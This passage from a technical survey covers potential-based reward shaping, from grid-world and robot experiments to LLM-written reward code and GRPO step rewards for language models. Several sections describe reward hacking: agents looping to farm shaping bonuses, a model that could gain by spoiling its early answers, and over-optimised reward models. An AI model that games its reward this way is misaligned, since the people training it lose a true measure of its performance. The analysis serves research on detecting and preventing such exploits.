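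Terminal states create a second distortion. Their potential has to be zero, so entering one from a state with a negative potential immediately gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), even if the terminal state is lava. Halfway to the goal on a 9-by-9 grid, a straight-line potential gives 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. An agent that keeps walking receives the same discounted total, spread over several steps. Shaping therefore never makes lava the better choice, but lava can look better while the critic still estimates a value of zero for every state.

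### The experiments of November 2026

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested these predictions in 160 training runs on two tasks, SimpleCrossing and LavaCrossing. In both, the agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through the single opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for the steps taken, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around it.

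The experiment compared training without shaping, with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, with a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles, and with a plain bonus for each reduction in the straight-line distance. Both potentials were scaled to −1 at the start. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps with the same PPO settings. The table gives the success rate averaged over training, so learning earlier raises the score.

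| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |

In LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat no shaping by 0.27 with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and by 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). It beat the straight-line potential by 0.39 and 0.34, respectively. The 0.27 gain over no shaping is only just statistically significant, but the result replicated convincingly with the smaller view. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit in either task, and it reliably slowed learning in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, by 0.12 (p = 0.002).

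The reason seems to be exploration. Once the unshaped agents had learned to avoid lava, they mostly failed by running out of time, and in 88% of those episodes they never got past the barrier. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the opening, while the straight-line potential can lead them up to the barrier and leave them there. With the larger view, agents trained on the straight-line potential ran out of time without crossing in 23% of final test episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest path. In SimpleCrossing with the larger view, unshaped agents learned so quickly that shaping could not help much.

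Lava deaths followed the prediction. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5×5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The extra early crashes are harmless for a simulated agent, and the shortest-path learners still ended up with the highest success rates. On a real robot, doubling the number of early crashes could rule the method out.

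Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava, as a designer might do to warn the agent. This didn't change the speed of learning, and early deaths were slightly more frequent, at 56.3%. This kind of warning seems awkward because, under the formula, it discourages entering a cell beside the lava but also raises the shaping reward for stepping from there into the lava by the same 0.118. The opening is next to lava too, so the lower potential also applies to the only way through.

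All 20 runs with the plain bonus failed. The bonus uses the same distance as the straight-line potential, but only the potential penalizes the agent for going back. With the plain bonus, an agent that steps forward, turns round, steps back and turns round again uses six actions and can collect up to 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0 after discounting, more than the task reward for reaching the goal. The trained agents looped in almost every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, their bonuses totalled 11.0 to 11.5 before discounting, compared with at most 2.5 for the straight-line potential.

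### Loops that a shift did not cure

The most puzzling result is from SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, where three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, although every unshaped run did. The failed agents went in loops until time ran out. Before discounting, they earned between 2.51 and 2.77 per episode, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal, as expected from the per-step term.

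To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states. In theory, this shift hardly affects the ranking of policies, but it makes the per-step term zero or negative, so loitering no longer earns shaping reward. Two of ten runs still never learned. Average success over training was 0.61, no better than the 0.65 without the shift and well below the 0.94 without shaping. The shift also gives the last step into the goal a shaping penalty of nearly 1.

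Their conclusion that the per-step term alone doesn't explain the loops is fair, but the test is weaker than it looks. The shifted term is zero at the start and grows only as the agent gets closer to the goal. The totals in the failed runs match those of an agent that spends its whole episode at between two thirds and four fifths of the starting distance from the goal. In that range, the shift replaces a gain of about 0.007 per step with a penalty of 0.002 or 0.003, which removes the incentive to loop but gives the agent little reason to leave.

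Another possible explanation is that the critic can't fully cancel the potential. To do so, it has to learn V − Φ, but Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, which a critic with a 5-by-5 view can't see. The part it can't cancel would then keep disturbing the policy indefinitely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't test this. They did test whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, measured by the steps from the barrier to the goal, and found no detectable difference.

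They preregistered the main comparisons, which makes those results more trustworthy than most in this field. The analyses of death rates and loops are exploratory, and they chose the shifted potential after seeing the loops. The study covers two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which they didn't tune for each reward. The potentials also gave the learner information from a map that wasn't part of its observations. A fairer test of shaping would give the shortest-path distance directly to the critic and measure how much of shaping's benefit remains.

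### Rewards on a different scale

Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best. But in the trading game it lowered PPO's payoff in all five runs, with the average falling from −5.75 to −34.99, and the share of the variation in returns that the critic explained fell from 93% to 42%. Training programs therefore often normalise rewards, but this causes other problems.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's program divides each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. If an unshaped agent rarely succeeds and its returns have a standard deviation of 0.1, a goal reward of 0.95 becomes 9.5. If shaping raises the standard deviation to 0.5, the same reward becomes 1.9, so shaping meant only as a hint also reduces the task reward. The divisor also changes during training, so a potential may be divided by one number when the agent enters a state and by a slightly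 different one when it leaves. This is the mistake of putting a changing weight outside the difference, although the error per step is usually small. *K-Score* (2026) points out that running statistics are a problem whenever the distribution of rewards changes during learning, which happens as soon as the policy improves.

Many PPO programs also normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this often helps but, unlike subtracting a baseline, changes the direction of the update. Normalisation can also defeat the common precaution of multiplying the potential by a small number, such as 0.1, to keep the hint weak. If no episode in the batch succeeds and the critic is still near zero, all the advantages come from shaping, and dividing by their standard deviation restores them to full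 size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same effect for language-model agents, where a shaping term that barely changes returns can still dominate the advantages.

### Stopped episodes and hidden states

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used interface for training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination means no further reward is possible. Truncation means the episode reached a time limit, so the learner should add the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. Confusing the two changes the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Q-learning on a grid with two goals treated the time limit as termination and failed to learn the policy that is best without a limit.

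With shaping, the right potential at a time limit depends on how the program values the future beyond it. Suppose an episode stops in a state with Φ = −0.7. If the program counts the future as worth nothing, Grześ's rule applies and the potential there should be zero. If the program adds the critic's estimate, the potential should stay at −0.7, because the estimate of a critic adapted to shaping is V + 0.7 and the potential cancels the extra 0.7. Setting it to zero would make stopping there look 0.7 too good, and the error grows with distance from the goal. The same applies when the window ends mid-episode. The programmer also has to fetch the right estimate, because, as *rl-triton* (2026) notes, the next value in memory after a truncated episode belongs to the start of another one.

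A limited view doesn't by itself break the guarantee, because the shaping rewards cancel along every run, whatever the agent can see. Any two policies based on observations therefore keep their difference in return. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a model's scores of camera images as the potential for PPO on eight robot tasks, and states that the guarantee doesn't apply because an image shows only part of the state. That seems too pessimistic about returns. The cancellation requires only that the score on arriving at a state match the score on leaving it, and that the score be zero where the episode terminates. A partial view can still hurt learning if the critic can't work out the potential from what it sees.

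### Robots

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) suggests that faster learning may not be the main benefit of potentials. Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds, using PPO with windows of 24 steps, about a quarter of a second. They gave it three common hints: keep the torso upright, the body at a height of 0.6 metres, and the legs symmetrical. The robot received these hints as direct rewards at every step in one condition and as potentials in another, with ten runs per condition.

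Potentials made learning only marginally faster, but the variance between runs was 0.95 with them, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 without hints. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the results changed much less with potentials than with direct rewards. Large direct rewards made the robot follow the hint at the expense of running. The reward for an upright torso hurt running the most, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. With direct rewards the body stayed at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height, whereas with potentials it settled at 0.639 metres.

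Besides saving time, the hints improved the robot's gait. Without them, it learned to run with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of hint corrected this. An exact potential wouldn't have changed which gait was optimal, so training without hints had probably settled on a worse one.

Jeon and colleagues, however, found training unstable with the exact formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 for the advantages. Dropping γ removes the per-step term, which is the same as adding a direct reward of 0.01Φ(s′) to the exact formula, so they gave up policy invariance. Their controller acts 100 times per second, so the potential changes very little between steps. With the exact formula, the per-step term can easily outweigh that change and make the shaping reward negative even when posture improves.

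Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, report larger gains with learned potentials. They chose SAC over PPO because PPO's multi-step returns cancel the shaping terms, which is strictly true only in the cases above. Their method addresses the problem of the driver who brakes on ice that the log doesn't record. For each action in a state, it takes the share of the time p that the recorded operator chose that action and computes

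p × (logged value of the action) + (1 − p) × (best value possible)

and the potential is the largest result. If the operator took an action 80% of the time, with a logged value of 5 and a best possible value of 10, the result is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The second part allows for the possibility that the action would have done very well in the cases where the operator avoided it for hidden reasons. Juliani and colleagues prove that this never underestimates the optimal value. For continuous states and actions they had to approximate several parts, so the proof doesn't cover the potentials they actually used. Policy invariance is unaffected.

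They tested it in 18 variants of six simulated robot tasks, each with one or more sensor readings removed. The recorded data came from robots with all their sensors.

| Method | Mean score relative to SAC without shaping | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential from the new method | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Potential from conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Potential from a reward learned from demonstrations (T-REX) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
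| SAC with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |

SAC with the new potentials scored higher than unshaped SAC in 15 of the 18 variants, but often by less than the spread between the five runs. Much of the mean comes from one variant, a one-legged hopper without four of its sensor readings, and the mean would be 1.14 without that variant. The improvement was clearer for the hopper without its thigh angle, whose score rose from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 with all sensors. Shaping did not help when the hopper lost all four readings of its joint and torso angles.

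SAC with memory has the highest mean because in a few tasks it could infer the missing readings from earlier ones. On the simulated cheetah without the angle of its front tip, it scored 7,957, compared with 2,055 for the new potential and 2,013 for unshaped SAC. A potential can indicate that a state is promising, but it can't supply a reading the policy needs to act. On the more complex Ant robot, memory made learning much worse. Juliani and colleagues didn't test memory and the new potential together.

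## Shaping with language models and for language models

The potentials in the robot experiments came from hand-picked hints or recorded data. A designer who has neither can describe the task in words and ask a language model for guidance. The model can write the whole reward function as code, or it can supply only a potential, which an ordinary program then puts into the shaping formula. Only the second method guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

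### Reward code that a model writes freely

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a Python function that calculates the reward at each step, then trained an agent on it with PPO. The function can store information during an episode, for example to give a bonus only once. Most of the tasks were small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

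Two kinds of mistake recurred. Some reward functions got details of the environment wrong, such as which number stands for which action. Others gave small rewards so often that they outweighed the task reward. One function gave 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that circles forever and spends a third of its actions turning collects about 1.3, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

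Wang and colleagues therefore added a repair loop. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a program checks whether the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. If so, it sends the language model a warning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model then revises its code, up to three times, before the full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

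| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With repairs | Written by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The repairs helped a lot in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but in LavaGap and FourRooms the agent did best with no shaping. Extra training doesn't explain the gain in DoorKey, since an unshaped agent trained for as many total episodes reached only 4.7%.

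It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. The prompt for repairs also contained a general list of common mistakes, which the prompt for a single attempt lacked. When Wang and colleagues kept this list and the success figures but removed the specific warnings, success was 87.6% in DoorKey and 70.7% in KeyCorridor. With only the figures, it was 68.6% and 11.5%. They then added the same list and a full description of the environment to the single-attempt prompt, and compared single attempts with repairs for three language models on both tasks. The differences ranged from −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six was statistically significant after correction. Much of the apparent benefit of debugging may come from telling the model about common mistakes at the start.

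The warning can also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the success rate was always zero, while the average reward was around 2,000. The program therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. On the one-legged Hopper, the resulting agents scored 525, compared with 882 for unshaped agents with the same number of episodes.

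### What a program can check

Before training, Wang and colleagues run each function in a restricted environment and reject it if it has syntax errors or crashes on dummy inputs. In their comparison of three models, they also checked for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers, and every function they evaluated passed. These checks catch misuse of the interface, but they don't test whether a reward changes the optimal policy. For example, a reward of 0.02 per forward step passes all of them. Wang and colleagues accordingly don't claim that their rewards preserve the optimal policy.

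A stricter test follows from the telescoping sum. If a shaping reward is potential-based, any two runs of equal length between the same two states must have the same discounted total. An agent facing a wall can turn left and then right, or push forward twice, and both runs return it to its starting state after two actions. The function that rewards forward actions gives the first run a total of 0 and the second 0.02 + 0.0198 = 0.0398, so it is not potential-based. The test can be run without knowing the potential, but the program has to treat any information the function stores as part of the state.

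In a small environment, a program could also search for the potential that best fits the code. Because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is linear in the values of Φ, linear programming can find the fit with the smallest maximum error ε. The bound for almost potential-based rewards then limits the loss to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. In a large environment, the program can only sample transitions, so it may be able to prove that a reward is not potential-based but can't prove that it is.

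A reward can fail the test without being harmful. A one-time bonus for picking up the key fails, although the agent needs the key anyway. The bonus can still change the best route. Suppose one route reaches the key after 10 steps and the goal after 20, and another reaches the key after 3 steps and the goal after 21. With a bonus of 0.2 and a goal reward of 1, the agent gains about 0.013 by reaching the key earlier and loses about 0.008 by reaching the goal later, so it prefers the slower route, which most designers could accept.

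It is much simpler to have the model write only Φ and let a fixed program calculate the difference. The program then only has to check that Φ is bounded and always gives the same value for the same state, and set it to zero at terminal states. These checks cannot show that Φ is useful.

### A potential from pairs of pictures

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko take this approach with robot arms. They show a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, two camera images and a short goal such as "Open a drawer", and ask which image is closer to the goal. A small network then learns a score r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image 1 is

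exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If the scores are 1 and −1, the network gives the first image an 88% chance of winning. The potential maps each score into the range from 0 to 0.9, which here gives 0.66 and 0.24. Because the potential stays below the goal reward of 1, reaching the goal still earns a positive reward. Every 4,000 steps, the program collects 20 more comparisons and updates the network.

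The labels were poor. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, and the models managed the following:

| Task | Correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| Open the microwave | 75.3% |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% |
| Press a button | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 54.7% |
| Open a door | 48.5% |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% |

On the last four tasks in the list, the model chose the second image in a pair at least 80% of the time. Since the order of each pair is random, this bias mostly produces contradictory labels that cancel out.

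Over five runs per task, shaping still sped up learning in all five tasks whose labels were better than chance, and helped slightly in the other two. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, learns from the same kind of labels but adds the score directly to the task reward. It did about as well as shaping in the window and microwave tasks, but interfered with learning in the button, burner and light-switch tasks, where it could settle on a worse policy. When the score is added directly, a robot in a state with an undeservedly high score receives that score again on every step it stays there.

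Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that gave a chosen share of correct labels. Over 20 runs on the door task, learners given only wrong labels tended to start more slowly than unshaped learners, but they still learned the task and finished ahead. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even bad shaping may have improved exploration. Memory size could also have contributed, because the shaped learners stored 200,000 past transitions and the unshaped ones stored a million. The result shows that the potential didn't prevent learning, but showing that wrong labels are better than none would require a comparison with equal memory sizes.

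### Scores for a changing subgoal

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a similar role for text models. A language model breaks the task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this score times a constant. In a numerical check on a three-state task, the optimal policy was the same under four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward.

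The published formula has a gap that the check doesn't cover. It uses the same subgoal for both potentials in a step:

F = γΦ(next state, current subgoal) − Φ(current state, current subgoal)

Suppose the agent picks up the key, which completes its subgoal with a score of 1, and the next subgoal, opening the door, starts with a score of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 on arrival but loses only 0.1 on leaving, so it keeps a discounted bonus of 0.89. If the agent can complete each subgoal only once, this is a milestone bonus. But the framework also replans at regular intervals, and if a new plan contains a subgoal that the agent can undo and complete again, it can collect the bonus again. Using the new subgoal in the potential on arrival, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' stage potentials, fixes this.

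The potential at the terminal state also needs care. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the check gives an optimal value of 0.71. A terminal potential of zero would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the check evidently kept the terminal potential at 1. This did not change the optimal policy in a task with only one exit, but it could with several exits, as in Grześ's example.

The framework's training experiment doesn't test the shaping either. Scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks, so the agent trained without shaping and received only the subgoals. Plain PPO solved DoorKey in 28.1% of episodes and the agent with subgoals in 9.3%, over three short runs each. The plans contained phrases such as "Turn left to face east again", which the program for detecting completed subgoals didn't recognise, so the agent never got past the first one.

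### Many answers to one prompt

When a language model is the learner, its reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, is a relative of PPO that has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the resulting advantage.

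This has a simple consequence for shaping. Treat the prompt q as the starting state, each token or step as an action, and the finished answer as a terminal state with a potential of zero. There is usually no discounting, so γ = 1. The shaping rewards along answer i then add up to −Φ(q), whatever the answer contains:

return with shaping = Rᵢ − Φ(q)

All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so their mean also falls by Φ(q). Subtracting it gives

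[Rᵢ − Φ(q)] − [mean of R − Φ(q)] = Rᵢ − mean of R

Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the prompt's potential is 0.4. Shaping changes the returns to 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, with a mean of −0.15. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for the others, the same as without shaping. The standard deviation doesn't change either.

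A PPO critic takes time to learn to cancel a potential, but here the cancellation is immediate and complete. If the program scores only whole answers, even the perfect potential has no effect on any update. Any gain from rewards for intermediate steps must therefore come from assigning different credit to different steps of an answer, or from rewards that are not exactly potential-based.

Step-level credit can be very informative. Suppose a proof takes two steps, and the potential is the chance of success, which is 0.4 at the start and 0.7 after a good first step. For simplicity, the credit for a whole answer is its reward minus 0.4.

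| Answer | Credit for the whole answer | First step alone | Second step alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both steps are good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The second step is wrong | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Scoring the whole answer penalises the good first step whenever the second one fails. Scoring the steps separately avoids this, and the credits in each row still add up to the same total.

But the theorem about potentials concerns total returns. A learner that credits each step only with its own reward is not maximising the total, so it depends on the potential being accurate. If the potential after the good first step were mistakenly 0.2, that step would get a reward of −0.2 in both answers. In the successful answer, the second step would earn 0.8, which would correct the total, but the learner would credit none of it to the first step.

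### Rewards for the steps of a proof

Mathematical proofs offer unusually reliable step rewards, because a proof checker such as Lean examines every step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained language models with 7 billion parameters to write whole proofs as sequences of commands called tactics. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If not, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get −0.1. They subtract the share of successful proofs in the group from each tactic's reward and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic.

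The table shows how many problems one of the models, STP-Lean, solved within 32 or 64 attempts. The standard deviations are up to one percentage point.

| Training reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Whole proof and tactics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

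These gains are small, and a second model improved by similar or smaller amounts. Changing where the program put the credit had about as large an effect. With 64 attempts on MiniF2F, spreading the same tactic rewards over all tokens gave 57.8%, and putting them on the last token of each tactic gave 57.5%.

Kim and Yun relate their rewards to potential-based shaping but claim no guarantee. The ideal potential would be the chance of completing the proof from its current state, but they don't estimate it. They show that, for any one finished proof, one can work backwards to find potentials whose differences equal the tactic rewards. But each proof needs its own potentials. For a successful proof with five tactics, the starting potential would have to be −5. For a failed proof with three sound tactics and two from the error onwards, it would have to be 0.35. Both proofs begin from the same prompt,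 so no single potential fits both. Their total tactic rewards differ by 5.35, and subtracting the group's mean cannot remove that difference.

The rewards therefore no longer have the exact form, and much of what they add repeats the verdict on the whole proof. If one of four proofs succeeds, each of its tactics gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while in the failed proofs sound tactics get −0.30 and the others get −0.35. Only this gap of 0.05 distinguishes good steps from bad ones. When Kim and Yun removed it, MiniF2F results fell by about half a point with 64 attempts and rose by about half a point with 32, while ProofNet results fell by about one point. The tactic rewards do have an effect when all four proofs fail and the ordinary GRPO advantage is zero.

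Lean can also check only whether a step is legal, not whether it helps to finish the proof. In one failed attempt at an olympiad problem, the model wrote nine correct special cases of an equation and then called a tactic that couldn't prove the rest. That final tactic got the larger penalty, though the plan had been hopeless from early on. A potential that estimated the chance of success would have fallen sooner.

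### Rewards for using a tool

Some tasks have no checker for intermediate steps, but the program can still ask the learner for an early answer. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The program makes the model answer once just before the code runs and again after it has studied the result. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, and the reward for using the tool is

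Δ = score after − score before

A crop receives a reward Δ of 2 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, −2 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if it changes nothing. The method normalises Δ within the group and weights it at 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. It also withholds credit for the final answer from the parts of the response that, according to Δ, were not responsible for that answer.

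Across twelve benchmarks, the model averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of its kind. Its training data also differed, so the tests that remove one component at a time are more informative. On five benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0%. The average fell to 70.0% when every token received credit for the final answer, and to 67.5% when the program rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference. Rewarding the sum lets a model earn more by writing its answer down early, which raises both scores. Taking the difference removes this incentive. With the sum, the training reward rose quickly at first, then levelled off below that of ordinary GRPO.

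With the early answer's score as the potential, Δ looks like undiscounted potential-based shaping. Feng and colleagues call this a soundness argument, not a guarantee, because they normalise Δ and apply it to whole answers, and an early answer only approximates the value of a state. Their method also switches this reward off when Δ is negative. A more basic reason is that Δ omits two parts of exact shaping, the change from the prompt to the first early answer and the reset of the potential to zero at the end. If both were included, every answer would have the same total shaping reward. Δ keeps only the change between those two parts, and the model's own reasoning determines where that change starts.

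This creates an incentive that their argument does not cover. Suppose all eight final answers in a group are correct, but only four were correct before the model used the tool. The final answers all have the same score, so they give no signal. After normalisation, Δ gives about −1 to the answers that were right all along and +1 to those that were wrong at first. A model could therefore gain by spoiling or withholding its early answer. The experiments show no sign of this, and responses became shorter during training. Still, a designer who gave Δ a larger weight would have to watch for it.

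### When the reward itself is learned

Lean and the answer checker supply a task reward that shaping can preserve. No program can supply such a reward for an instruction such as "write a helpful reply", so developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Müller and Kudenko use for images, and train the language model on the reward model's scores. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a shaping reward from replacing the reward. A reward model trained on preferences replaces the reward when its scores are the only reward the learner gets, because there is then no separate task reward R.

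Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, and GRPO subtracts that number. The differences between the scores do matter, and potential-based shaping preserves them even when they are wrong. Shaping therefore leaves the reward model's optimal policy unchanged, and that policy may be bad for the people who made the comparisons.

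Training harder makes such errors worse. Suppose ordinary answers have a score of 1 and a true value of 1, but one answer in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model scores highly, so it gets a score of 2 despite a true value of 0. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 answers gives an average true value of 0.99. With 1,000 answers the average falls to 0.37, and with 10,000 it is almost zero. This fall in true value while the score keeps rising is called over-optimisation. Shaping that helped the learner find high scores sooner would also lead it to the flawed answers sooner.

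The 2026 robot experiments provide some evidence, because their true reward was known. RL-VLM-F's learned score led to worse policies in some tasks even when added to the true reward, and without that reward nothing would have counted against the score's errors. Müller and Kudenko also cite a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, in which reward models trained on AI preferences worked better than generated code or direct numerical scores, but were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. So a learned reward can be the best available and still be unsafe to maximise without limit, as one would expect from Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable proxies.

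A designer who distrusts the reward needs a correction that does change the optimal policy. A common one is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a penalty of strength B, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/B) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, this gives:

| Strength of the penalty | Share of flawed answers under the best policy |
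| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The penalty works by making the policy worse at maximising the score, so it also discourages answers that deserve their high scores. New comparisons can correct the score itself, particularly if they include kinds of answers the policy has only recently begun to produce.
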